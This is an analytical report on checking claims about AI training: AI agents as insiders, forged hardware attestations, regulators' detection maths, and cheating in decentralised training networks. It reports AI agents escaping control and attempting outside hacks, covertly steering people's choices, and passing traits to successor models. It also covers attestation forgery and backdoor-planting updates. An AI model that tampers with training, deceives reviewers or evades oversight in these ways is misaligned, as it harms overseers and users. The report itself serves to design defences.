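AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with access to a company's systems, now write much of the code that an insider might tamper with. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, 2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company put the share above 90% by November. It also cites Anthropic's estimates that about 30,000 agents were at work there at any one time in August, and that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

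*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) proposed applying personnel security methods to AI systems, and noted that few cases of AI insiders had come to light, partly because nobody was looking. Pistillo and colleagues describe incidents in 2026 in which agents at all the leading companies escaped control to some degree, and some tried to hack outside organisations. Agents now help to filter training data, write training code and supply the reward signal in later training, so they have the access that a human insider would need. The 2026 incidents don't show that an agent has falsified a training record.

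An agent could also influence its successor without writing any suspicious training examples. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's harmless-looking output picks up the other model's traits. This works only if both models come from the same base model, which is common within one company. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model generated each piece of synthetic data.

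An attestation is about as strong against an AI agent as against an engineer with a laptop, since the agent can't enter the server room without human help. The approval of changes is the weaker point. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, of which people review about 50. They also cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. If one agent writes a change and another copy of the same model approves it, the second signature is hardly an independent opinion.

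Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers by sending them deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. The company can also require a person to sign certain actions, such as releasing a model or changing a dataset, using a key stored on a device that the person has to touch.

### Insiders in charge

These defences assume that someone honest controls the building, the keys and the reviewers. A head of infrastructure could send a technician to install the $159 device from the DDRop attack and then obtain a false attestation. An executive who controls the signing keys wouldn't need the device. Requiring two people to approve an action adds little protection if the second works for the first. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. They cite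 Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's falsified emissions tests as examples of what can happen when leaders are not accountable.

When the suspect is an insider, the evidence shouldn't depend on hardware that the insider controls. A zero-knowledge proof would meet that requirement, but an embedded auditor who can read the data and weights has an option that takes less computation. The auditor can keep their own copy of the log's hashes, choose steps at random after the training team has committed to them, and replay those steps on a machine that only the auditor controls. Nothing secret has to leave the company, and a stolen attestation key wouldn't help a cheater. Replay can still miss a swap at a single step, and the auditor still has to check the data for poison.

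The auditor must also report to someone the executive can't dismiss. A board can fill that role if the chief executive is the suspect. If the board is involved too, the company can't credibly check itself, so the verifier has to come from outside, such as an auditor required by law.

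## Claims made to a domestic regulator

A developer's leaders can't dismiss a domestic regulator as they can their own auditor, but they may still try to deceive it. The developer owns its machines or rents them in bulk, and an owner can forge an attestation with parts that cost less than $1,000. But the state has jurisdiction over the developer's managers, engineers and suppliers. It can search premises with a warrant, demand records, question staff and punish anyone who lies. It can also check the developer's account against chip distributors' sales records, cloud companies' invoices and the electricity supplier's meter readings.

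A developer that wants to keep doing business in the regulator's country is usually a covert adversary. Cryptographers measure protection against covert adversaries by the deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest side catches an attempt to cheat. A deterrence factor of 10% may be enough for a company that faces a heavy fine, but it would be useless for protecting a bank's signing keys, because a thief who succeeds nine times out of ten will keep trying.

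### What the law asks for

The AI Act's threshold was still 10^25 operations as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer counts the operations and must notify the Commission if a model exceeds the threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that enforcement depends on self-reporting because nobody has a technical means of checking the figure.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data among the activities that count towards that figure. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic text and 10^24 on fine-tuning. The developer could truthfully attest that each activity fell below the threshold, but the total, 1.05 × 10^25, exceeds it. The regulator therefore needs evidence about the total and some reason to believe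 that the developer has left nothing out.

The European Commission's right to request documents and information applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. If the documents are insufficient, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access to source code and the model's programming interface, but not searches of premises.

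The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch what the evaluators do. The list of what the Commission may ask for doesn't name the training data or the training cluster, but it is open-ended.

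The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because negligence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to prove that a false figure was deliberate.

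The American state laws also depend largely on what developers write about themselves. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits, so someone other than the developer must examine the evidence.

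Neither the EU provisions above nor the laws in California and New York require an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof of training. An auditor in Illinois could use either tool, but could also work from documents and interviews. The EU rules require developers to sign the files they submit with a qualified electronic signature, a legally recognised kind of digital signature, and this is the closest those rules come to requiring cryptographic evidence.

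### When a small chance of detection is enough

Suppose a developer gains G by lying, and pays a penalty F if the regulator catches it, which happens with probability d. If the developer keeps the gain either way, lying loses money on average when

d × F > G

A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum EU fine of €600 million. It could avoid €50 million in safety testing and launch delays by understating its computation. To deter this, the regulator would need a detection probability above 50/600, or 8.3%. If the regulator could also take back the €50 million, the threshold would fall to 7.7%.

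Now suppose the developer has filed 50,000 records, each describing what one server did during one period of the run, and a fraction p of them are false. By the same reasoning as for sampled proofs, n random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the records are false, eight checks have a 7.7% chance of finding one, and nine have an 8.6% chance. So nine checks are enough to make the lie unprofitable, while being 99% sure of catching it would take about 460. The fine deters the developer from lying only if the developer knows about the checks and believes that the regulator will impose it.

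The developer can respond by falsifying fewer records. If 50 false records are enough to support the lie, the regulator needs 87 checks, and if five are enough, it needs 871. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they recognise a false record only half the time, the regulator needs 18 checks instead of the original nine.

Forged attestations are a worse problem than careless inspectors, because checking more records doesn't expose them if the regulator only verifies signatures. A developer with a stolen attestation key can sign false records, and every one will pass. The regulator has to compare each record with something the developer can't forge as easily, such as the electricity used by the building that houses the server or the testimony of the person on duty.

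The formula also fails if the developer lies by omission. A developer who does undeclared computation on servers that appear in none of its records has filed no false records, so p is zero. The regulator needs a list of servers that doesn't come from the developer. It could assemble one from distributors' sales records and cloud invoices, then pick servers at random and ask the developer to account for each. If 1% of the servers on that list did undeclared work, nine checks would again have an 8.6% chance of picking at least one of them.

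The same formula also gives a rough estimate of the chance that an insider will expose a fraud. A secret training run needs engineers, technicians and someone to pay the bills. If nine people know about it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is again 8.6%. Their decisions aren't fully independent, since colleagues who share a bonus or a fear of the boss may all stay silent. Even so, whistleblower protections such as those in SB 53 may deter a conspiracy as much as a modest programme of inspections.

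### When the fine is not enough

The example assumes that the developer can pay the fine, will have to pay it soon, and gains little compared with the fine. The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time and keeps the share of false records at 1%.

| Change to the example | What the fine is worth to the cheater today | Gain | Detection needed | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
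| None | €600 million | €50 million | 8.3% | 9 |
| Payment comes eight years later | €196 million | €50 million | 25.5% | 30 |
| Payment comes eight years later, and courts cancel half of such fines | €98 million | €50 million | 51% | 71 |
| The gain is ten times as large | €600 million | €500 million | 83% | 179 |
| The gain exceeds the fine | €600 million | €700 million | Impossible | No number is enough |
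| The company has only €40 million | €40 million | €50 million | Impossible | No number is enough |

The rows with delayed payment assume that the developer can earn 15% a year on its money until it pays. The eight-year delay is a guess, but the rules allow for long cases. Under the European Commission's July regulation, the Commission normally has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in all, not counting time when the EU's Court of Justice is reviewing the decision. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

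Limited liability is a more basic problem. A company can't pay more than it has, so a developer could limit what it would have to pay by putting a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law lets the regulator pursue the parent. A market for computing can require a deposit, but regulators seldom do. Young companies are also hard to deter because the maximum EU fine depends on turnover. For any developer with a turnover below about €1.67 billion, the maximum is less than €50 million, so no amount of checking would make the lie in the example unprofitable. American fines are smaller still. The maximum for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which wouldn't outweigh a €50 million gain even if detection were certain.

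Besides imposing fines, the Commission can, in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings. For a developer about to launch, a few months without European customers might cost more than the fine. Investors and customers may also leave a company that has lied to a regulator, and its executives may worry about prosecution. These risks make deterrence easier than the table suggests, except when the gain is very large. A company that believes it is months from a decisive lead over its rivals may be willing to accept any fine.

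### What an attestation adds to a subpoena

A regulator can subpoena a copy of the weights, but it then has to store them securely and find people who can examine them. Attestation lets the regulator make routine checks without a copy. Each month it could send the developer a fresh random number, and the enclaves would return signed reports containing that number, the program's hash and a count of the operations so far. Software could check thousands of these reports in minutes.

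The reports would also commit the developer to a detailed account during the run. Investigators who later obtained power records or internal messages could compare them with that account. A developer who had signed only a one-page summary could explain away a discrepancy much more easily.

A developer with an attestation key taken from one server could forge all the reports, and inspectors who opened other servers would find nothing wrong. But people have to buy the equipment, install it and run the forgery, and any of them could become a witness. If the regulator finds out, a device on the memory bus would be hard to explain as a mistake. So attestation can increase the legal risk of lying even when it does little to prevent the hardware's owner from forging reports.

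*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which enclaves attest to a model's test results. A regulator could use it to check what a developer reports about the finished model, but it doesn't verify training. The developer and the auditor each confirm that an enclave is running the agreed software. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions, which only the auditor and the regulator have seen. The enclave runs the test and signs a report that ties the score to hashes of the model, the program and the questions. The report goes into a public log.

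Because the questions stay secret, the developer can't train the model on them. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging, which serves a similar purpose but depends on the developer obeying. If the model later runs inside an enclave to serve customers, they can also get signed evidence that a reply came from the tested model. The hash of the weights could link the test and the replies to a training claim, as long as the training report named the same final weights.

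Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, running 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The enclaves couldn't use a GPU and had little memory, so the team compressed the model to 4-bit precision. The GPU run used the model's usual 16-bit precision.

| | Enclave, on an ordinary processor | Ordinary processor without an enclave | GPU |
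|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses on a safety test | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At the paper's prices, the prototype costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference when it runs in an enclave. The introduction's figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost over GPU inference comes from the lack of a GPU. The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. The team expects a version on GPUs that support enclaves to have an overhead of as little as five times.

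Time is a bigger obstacle than money. A test that generates 100,000 tokens would cost less than $6 in the enclave but take about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the GPU. A test a hundred times as long would take two months. The developer would also be reporting the score of a compressed copy, which is awkward for a regulator. An enclave can attest that the copy came from the full model, but the two may behave differently, as the 7.5-point gap on the knowledge test suggests.

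The prototype's users have to trust Amazon, which makes the enclaves and runs the data center. That could be acceptable when the developer is another company, but Amazon trains models too. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes forgery harder, but a flaw in any one product could expose the weights and the secret questions.

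### Proofs for data the regulator should not hold

Sometimes a regulator can't use its right to see the evidence, or would be unwise to. The data may include medical records that the developer has no right to pass on, or documents that another country's law forbids it to export. The regulator may also be unable to keep the evidence secret, because it has poor security or because the law requires it to share its files.

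Such sharing can happen under the Commission's procedure. After the Commission sends a company its preliminary findings, it has to give that company access to the case file. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read every document without redactions, under strict terms, including any secrets that a rival supplied. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document when the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the accused company's need to defend itself. If the owner of a secret misses the deadline for explaining why it is confidential, the Commission may treat it as non-confidential. A zero-knowledge proof in the same file would reveal only the statement it proves.

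*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework for audits of this kind. In its example, a bank has to show an auditor that a credit-risk score came from its approved model and approved input data, without revealing either. The bank commits to the model, and a Merkle root fixes the set of approved inputs. The framework then takes both sides through setup, key exchange, proof and verification. The auditor receives a short file that it can check without the bank taking part.

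The team tested on a single Apple workstation with 48 gigabytes of memory. For a logistic regression model with 110 parameters, proving one prediction took 0.6 seconds with one proof system and 0.4 seconds with another, and checking the proof took 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, respectively. The prediction itself takes 4.7 microseconds, so the proof multiplied the work by roughly 10,000 to 100,000. For enclaves, the team cites published figures of 1.05 to 2.13 times, on different models and hardware.

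Proofs for five image classifiers with between 415,000 and 3.5 million weights each took about 7.8 seconds, because the software pads each calculation to a standard size and all five happened to fit the same one. A much larger model would need a larger size and a longer proof.

A few seconds per proof is acceptable when an auditor asks about one disputed loan. It would be far too slow for every prediction in a busy service, so Scaramuzza and colleagues also tried proving only a random sample. With one proof per 1,000 predictions, the average time for the logistic regression fell to about 1.5 milliseconds per prediction. A hash chain fixed the record of the other predictions but did not prove them correct. The deterrence condition can help a regulator choose the sampling rate.

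None of these experiments involved training. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested only predictions because proofs for them are the most mature, and they suggest that others could add ZkAudit's training proofs to their framework. For a large language model, the regulator would have to wait for something like the June 2026 design, which its inventors think is about three years from a deployable proof of concept. They say its immediate use would be to enforce compute thresholds. The developer would commit to a limit before the run and prove during the run that it was staying within that limit.

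As with proofs of training, the bank could be using a different model for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend addressing this with evidence from the live service, such as an enclave's attestation, so the regulator would need both tools. They cite Volkswagen's emissions software, which behaved differently under test conditions than on the road.

Their threat model also assumes too much for a regulator who suspects the developer itself. It treats the prover as untrusted, but assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the scripts. In the example, the bank's side generates the key that the auditor uses to verify proofs. A dishonest bank might supply a key for a different statement, perhaps one that is always true. The regulator should therefore derive the key itself from the approved statement, or have someone it trusts do so.

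### Is legal access enough?

A regulator with employee-level access to a model may see little use for trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs. Its experts can read the source code, examine the weights for backdoors and follow up anything suspicious. They can also replay training steps on their own machines if the developer has kept the checkpoints and the regulator can obtain the data. Courts are used to invoices and witnesses, but a judge might need weeks of expert evidence to decide whether a proof system was sound. There are also few models to examine, since a 2025 count found only around 20 above the EU threshold.

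But that count leaves out the developers a regulator most needs to check. A company that reports 2 × 10^25 operations has already accepted the stricter duties. False claims are more likely to come from companies that report 9 × 10^24. There may be many more of these companies, each with several training runs to examine. A regulator can't send a team to every one, but it could ask all of them for attestations and save its experts for the cases that look wrong.

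Regulators' shortage of staff supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than it first appears. Schnabl and colleagues argue that automated audits would move costs from under-resourced regulators to developers, who can better afford them. But someone still has to review the attested software, and the audit of WhatsApp's system took twelve weeks. The saving therefore depends on developers using a common program for counting operations. If each wrote its own training program, the regulator would need many such reviews and might save nothing. Proofs have a similar problem, since Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that there was no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs. A law that required such a proof would have had little to refer to.

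Confidentiality is the best argument for using the tools. The Commission's experts must promise to protect what they see, and the Commission must consider their security arrangements before appointing them. Those duties make leaks less likely and give the developer someone to hold responsible, but stolen weights can't be recovered. Each copy is another target for a foreign intelligence service, and a public agency or a small consultancy may be easier to attack than the developer. A regulator can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, but then it depends on the developer's machines. It could instead bring its own sealed computer for replays and leave it there, so that the weights never leave the building.

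All of these options would be stronger if the law also required developers to file commitments to the dataset, the code and the starting weights before a large run, and to periodic checkpoints during it. This would be much cheaper than the other measures, and the hashing would cost little compared with the training. If an investigator asked for the files two years later, the developer couldn't substitute a cleaner dataset. It could still claim to have lost the original, so the law would also have to require it to keep the files and penalise it for failing to produce them.

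## Markets for training on strangers' machines

In an open market for computation, a buyer or a network pays people to train a model on hardware in their homes or server racks. Unlike a regulator, who knows whom to fine, the buyer may never learn the seller's name. Gensyn's *Verde* describes a market for hardware ranging "from data centers to Macbooks". According to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), the Pluralis project trained an 8-billion-weight model in June 2026 on thousands of GPUs, some in gaming computers.

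*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that anyone could join. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the limit in the example claim. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that decentralised runs are about 1,000 times smaller than the largest conventional ones. Decentralised runs are growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional runs. They would catch up in about five years if both rates held, which is far from certain.

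Each participant downloads the current weights, trains on a share of the data, and sends back the change in the weights. In the Covenant run, participants took 30 steps at a time and compressed the change at least 146-fold before uploading it. The network averaged these updates, and everyone began the next round from the result.

Each participant is both prover and operator, and claims that they did the work and that their update isn't poisoned. They have unlimited physical access to their own machines and can register under many names. A buyer can seldom sue them, because they may be anonymous or abroad, and few people would hire a lawyer over a $10 job.

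### What one stolen key can earn

0G, a company that runs a decentralised computing network, relies on attestation. Its *Why verification matters for decentralized AI training* describes a system in which nodes train inside enclaves and the network checks each node's attestation before applying its update. 0G claims that even the machine's owner can't tamper with an enclave. It names Intel SGX and AMD SEV as suitable, but TEE.fail and DDRop showed that an owner can defeat the protections on current Intel and AMD servers. The vendors say servers should be kept in guarded buildings, but on a decentralised network an attacker may keep the server at home.

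A stolen key is worth more in this market than in most, because its holder can sign reports for machines that don't exist and collect payment for each. We can estimate how much from Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its own token, TAO, for various kinds of AI work. It has 128 subnets, each with its own task. MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action* quotes the investor Barry Silbert's figure of more than $100 million a year for participants. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* says that each subnet has room for at most 192 miners, the participants who do the work. If miners received the whole $100 million and filled every place, the average would be about $4,000 a year per miner, or $11 a day.

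At that rate, one fake machine would earn back $1,000 of attack equipment in about three months, and 20 would do it in less than five days. The $159 DDRop device would pay for itself in two weeks on a single machine. These figures are rough because they leave out the attacker's labour and the price of TAO changes constantly. Earnings are also very uneven, and MPost reports that one subnet at one point paid top contributors as much as $18,000 a day. The subnets described below do not pay miners on the basis of an attestation, so the figures only suggest what cheats could earn from a network that did.

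The network could accept each processor's certificate only once. This would slow the attacker down, but they could still buy more processors, which cost far less than the GPUs they supposedly control. A list of approved processors would be safer, but would end open participation. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* adds that most GPUs have no enclave, so a network that requires one also turns away many honest owners.

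### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A zero-knowledge proof would hold up against an owner with physical access, but Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) say in *Verde* that producing one costs at least 10,000 times as much as the computation. For a job that costs $5 to run, the proof would cost at least $50,000. Buyers come to these markets for cheap computation, and none of the networks discussed below uses such proofs to check training.

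Some methods that need less computation look for signs of genuine training. In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves checkpoints and the verifier reruns the stretches of training where the weights changed most. Proof-of-Training-Data tests whether the model has partly memorised the examples it has just seen. Arun and colleagues cite practical attacks on such methods, and Gensyn says that both miss small changes to the data, such as a few examples that plant a backdoor.

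Verde, which Arun and colleagues developed at Gensyn, instead gives the same job to at least two providers and settles any disagreement with very little computation. Suppose a buyer hires Mara and Tom for the same 8,000-step training run. Both receive the starting weights, the data, and an exact list of operations, and each saves a checkpoint every 400 steps. At the end they submit hashes of their results, and the buyer accepts the result if the hashes match.

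If the hashes differ, a referee asks both for the hashes of their 20 checkpoints. The buyer can be the referee, since the work is light. Suppose Mara's and Tom's first 12 hashes match, up to step 4,800, but the 13th, at step 5,200, doesn't. They both rerun those 400 steps with a checkpoint every 20 steps, then rerun the first 20-step interval that ends in different hashes, with a checkpoint at every step. This isolates a single step that they started from the same state but finished in different states. Each has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the job. Saving more checkpoints during the original run would reduce the repetition but take more storage.

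A single step of a large model is still too much for a laptop, so Mara and Tom each break it into operations, such as matrix multiplications. They hash the inputs and outputs of each operation and send the referee the list of hashes. Each list must match the checkpoint hash its sender has already given, which is the root of a Merkle tree built from that list, so neither of them can now change their list. The referee finds the first entry where the two lists differ.

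If Mara and Tom performed different operations, the referee checks which one the buyer specified. If they used different inputs, the referee traces the input to the agreed checkpoint, the buyer's data, or an earlier operation they agreed on. If only the outputs differ, the referee computes that one operation. Arun and colleagues say this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

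The method catches poisoning as well as skipped work, as long as the buyer's own data and code are clean. If Tom adds even one training example, his inputs will no longer match the data he was given, even if the finished model looks harmless.

It also needs at least one honest provider. If Mara and Tom return the same false result, there is no dispute and the buyer accepts it. If they return two different false results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. An attacker with many identities can try to take both places. If the network chooses two providers at random and the attacker holds 10% of the identities, the attacker gets both places in about 1% of jobs. With half the identities, the attacker gets both in 25%. Adding a third provider would cut that to 12.5%, but the buyer would have to pay for another full training run.

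### Why honest results have to match exactly

Verde compares hashes, so results that differ by a single bit count as a disagreement. Two honest providers with different GPU models will soon get slightly different weights because of rounding. The referee would trace their disagreement to an operation that both performed honestly and recompute it. Its result would match at most one of theirs, so at least one honest provider would be found at fault because of its GPU.

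Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. It computes many entries of a matrix product at once but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed sequence, which leaves some of the GPU's processors idle. RepOps made training a 1-billion-weight Llama model take 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Two providers together therefore use 3.3 times the GPU time of an ordinary run on the same GPU with A100s, and 9.5 times with T4s.

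Those comparisons use only 32-bit numbers. Large runs mostly use faster 16-bit formats, so their penalty for switching to the tested version of RepOps would be higher. That version also guaranteed matching results only when each provider used a single GPU, whereas each Covenant participant was expected to have at least eight. According to Gensyn's documentation, its newer software, REE, can spread models of up to 72 billion weights over several GPUs and still reproduce results bit for bit. But REE only runs models that have already been trained.

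### Deposits and random audits

Doing every job twice is expensive, so Gensyn suggests having one provider do the training and a second rerun one randomly chosen stretch between two checkpoints. This works only if the penalty for cheating is much larger than the payment for the job. To impose such a penalty, the network can take a deposit, called a stake, from each provider and keep it if the provider cheats.

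Suppose a provider does no work, sends back invented numbers and hopes to collect a payment g. The network audits a job with probability a. An audit always exposes the fraud, and the provider then loses both the payment and a stake S. Cheating loses money on average when a × S is greater than (1 − a) × g, or

a > g / (g + S)

With a $10 payment and a $500 stake, the audit rate has to exceed 10/510, or about 2%, to make cheating unprofitable on average. The same calculation applies to a regulator that could recover a liar's gains, but the network already holds the money, so it doesn't need to go to court or find the cheat.

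Extra identities help a cheat a great deal if getting caught means losing only the identity, but not if each identity has to put down its own $500, which the network keeps until the audit is over. If a new identity costs $1, the network has to audit more than 10/11 of jobs, or 91%, to deter cheating. If new identities are free, even auditing every job would leave the cheat no better or worse off. A large stake also keeps out some honest people, since $500 is about six weeks' income at $11 a day.

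If half the auditors collude with the cheat and approve its false results, the network has to audit 3.9% of jobs instead of 2%, and if 90% do, it has to audit about 20%. The cheat could also bribe an honest auditor. Being caught turns a $10 gain into a $500 loss, so the cheat would pay up to $510 for silence, and the network has to make the auditor's reward for reporting fraud, or penalty for hiding it, larger than that. Auditors who almost never find fraud can also save money by approving jobs without rerunning them, unless the network sometimes plants a false result to test them.

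Stakes are a good defence against laziness but a poor one against sabotage, because the condition also assumes that the cheat wants only the $10. If somebody would pay $100,000 to put a backdoor in the model, a $500 stake would deter them only if the network audited more than 99.5% of the work. A saboteur may also need to falsify only one stretch of training, which an audit of a different stretch would miss.

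### What current networks check

In practice, the networks differ mainly in whether they vet people, rerun their work, or judge it by its effect on the model:

| Network | Who can join | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect (INTELLECT-1) | Approved participants | Approval |
| Nous Research (Psyche Consilience) | Approved participants | Approval |
| Bittensor subnet 3 (Covenant-72B) | Anyone | Scores each update by its effect on the model's loss |
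| Bittensor subnet 9 (IOTA) | Anyone | Secretly reruns part of a miner's work |
| 0G | Owners of machines with enclaves | Attestation, by 0G's account |
| Gensyn | Anyone, by design | Verde, used for evaluations but not currently for training |

Gensyn designed Verde for training, but says that it now operates in Judge, a system for checking the verdicts of AI models. Gensyn's main public product is Delphi, a prediction market settled by AI models, which went live on 22 April 2026 according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes runs that produce a receipt tying the answer to the model, prompt and settings, and anyone who doubts the answer can rerun the job. RL Swarm, Gensyn's earlier framework for training over the internet, is now archived as a discontinued product, and the documentation states that "No official swarms are running at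 this time." So Verde's use in Judge is not evidence that it works for training at scale.

Prime Intellect and Nous Research avoided much of the problem by choosing their participants. Covenant-72B's report describes both runs in the table as whitelisted. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, used at most 14 nodes at a time. An organiser who knows the operators can permanently exclude one who cheats, and may be able to sue. Prime Intellect also developed Toploc, which checks a finished model's output while allowing for small rounding differences. Gensyn, a competitor, argues that allowing for these differences can't work for training, because they grow from step to step.

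Covenant-72B had no whitelist and relied on a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain how it works. A validator, a participant who grades the others, measures the model's loss on some text, applies one participant's update, and measures the loss again. The more the loss falls, the better the score:

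score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here L is the loss, θ the current weights, Δ the update, and β a small number that limits the size of the trial step. This test takes much less computation than repeating the training, but a participant could score well by copying somebody else's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant different data. If an update doesn't reduce the loss more on the assigned data than on random data, the participant probably didn't train on the assigned data, and their score falls.

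Gauntlet also squares the scores before it divides the money, which makes small fake participants unprofitable. If scores rise in proportion to computing power, someone who enters ten GPUs as one participant gets a weight of 100, while entering them as ten participants gives a total weight of 10.

According to 0G, Bittensor nodes that submit bad updates lose their stake. Lidin and colleagues describe a milder penalty, in which validators put up a stake but an ordinary participant who cheats loses only score and future payments. The system can remove a bad participant quickly, and it scales every update to a similar size so that none can dominate the average. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper, however, that some malicious participants may go undetected.

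For example, an update could plant a backdoor by lowering the loss on ordinary text while also teaching the model to respond to a rare phrase, which the validator's samples would be unlikely to contain. 0G makes a similar criticism. It has a rival product to sell, but nothing in Gauntlet's design rules out the attack. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a general knowledge test, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's older Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. The score is good evidence that participants did useful work, but the test doesn't check for hidden behaviour.

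Gauntlet also can't support the kind of training claim a regulator would want. By design, it lets participants change their settings or train on more data than they were assigned, because this may improve the model. Nobody can then be sure what data the model was trained on or how many operations the training took.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) describes a system closer to replay. A central coordinator gives each miner a few of the model's layers, so nobody needs a machine large enough for the whole model. A validator secretly picks a miner at random and repeats part of their work. Payment depends on how much work the miner completes while being monitored, and because miners don't know when that is, they have to work honestly all the time.

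IOTA compares the two sets of numbers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, rather than requiring them to be identical. This tolerates rounding differences between honest miners' GPUs, but it also leaves room for small deliberate errors. Adding an error 1% as long as the true result, at right angles to it, lowers the similarity only to 0.99995. It is unknown whether a saboteur could plant a backdoor this way, and Quinque and colleagues call their results preliminary. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) lists crediting contributions reliably, while some participants fail or cheat, as a critical direction for future research.

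### When the buyer has secrets

Most of these checks depend on showing the work to more people. Verde gives the data and weights to at least two strangers, and possibly a referee. Gauntlet's participants all hold the full model and download one another's updates. IOTA gives each miner only part of the model, but an attacker with enough identities could collect the rest, and IOTA keeps its data in a globally accessible database. This exposure doesn't matter if the model and data are public, as they are in many of these projects, but a hospital with private data or a company with valuable weights couldn't use these checks.

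A zero-knowledge proof doesn't keep the data private from the stranger either, because the stranger has to see the data to compute the proof. Lee and colleagues therefore choose enclaves for Atoma's network. Atoma pays extra to node operators with suitable hardware and sends private jobs only to them.

This protects the buyer from an operator who controls only the software, provided the enclave has no exploitable flaw. It offers little protection against an operator who puts an interposer in the machine. Audits and stakes can't make up for this, because an operator can copy the data and still do the training correctly, so every hash will match and the buyer may never find out. A buyer with secrets would do better to rent enclaves from a known cloud company, which has guards, could lose other customers if it were caught, and can be sued.

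## States that can alter or make their own chips

A buyer can sue a cloud company and a regulator can fine one, but neither has much power over a foreign government. Unlike a private owner of a machine, a government that wants to falsify a training claim can also order a chip vendor to cooperate, alter chips before anyone installs them, or have its own factories make different ones. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the prover and the verifier are both governments working with all their domestic companies, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's secrets.

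Suppose the United States and China have agreed to keep every training run below 10^25 operations. Each country is the prover for its own models and the verifier for the other's.

### What a state can do to an attestation

A vendor's signing keys are probably the most useful thing a state could obtain. With the key that certifies processors, it could create an attestation key on an ordinary laptop, issue a certificate for a processor that was never made, and sign any report it wanted. Gloria Z points out that this doesn't require a physical chip. A state might get the key by ordering the vendor to hand it over, stealing it, or recruiting a vendor employee.

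A vendor can revoke the certificates that depend on a key a cheater extracted from one server, but it can't easily revoke its own root key, because every genuine chip depends on that key too. Inspectors could count the machines in a data centre and notice certificates for processors that aren't there, but the count wouldn't reveal a second key that the state had certified under the identity of a processor that is there.

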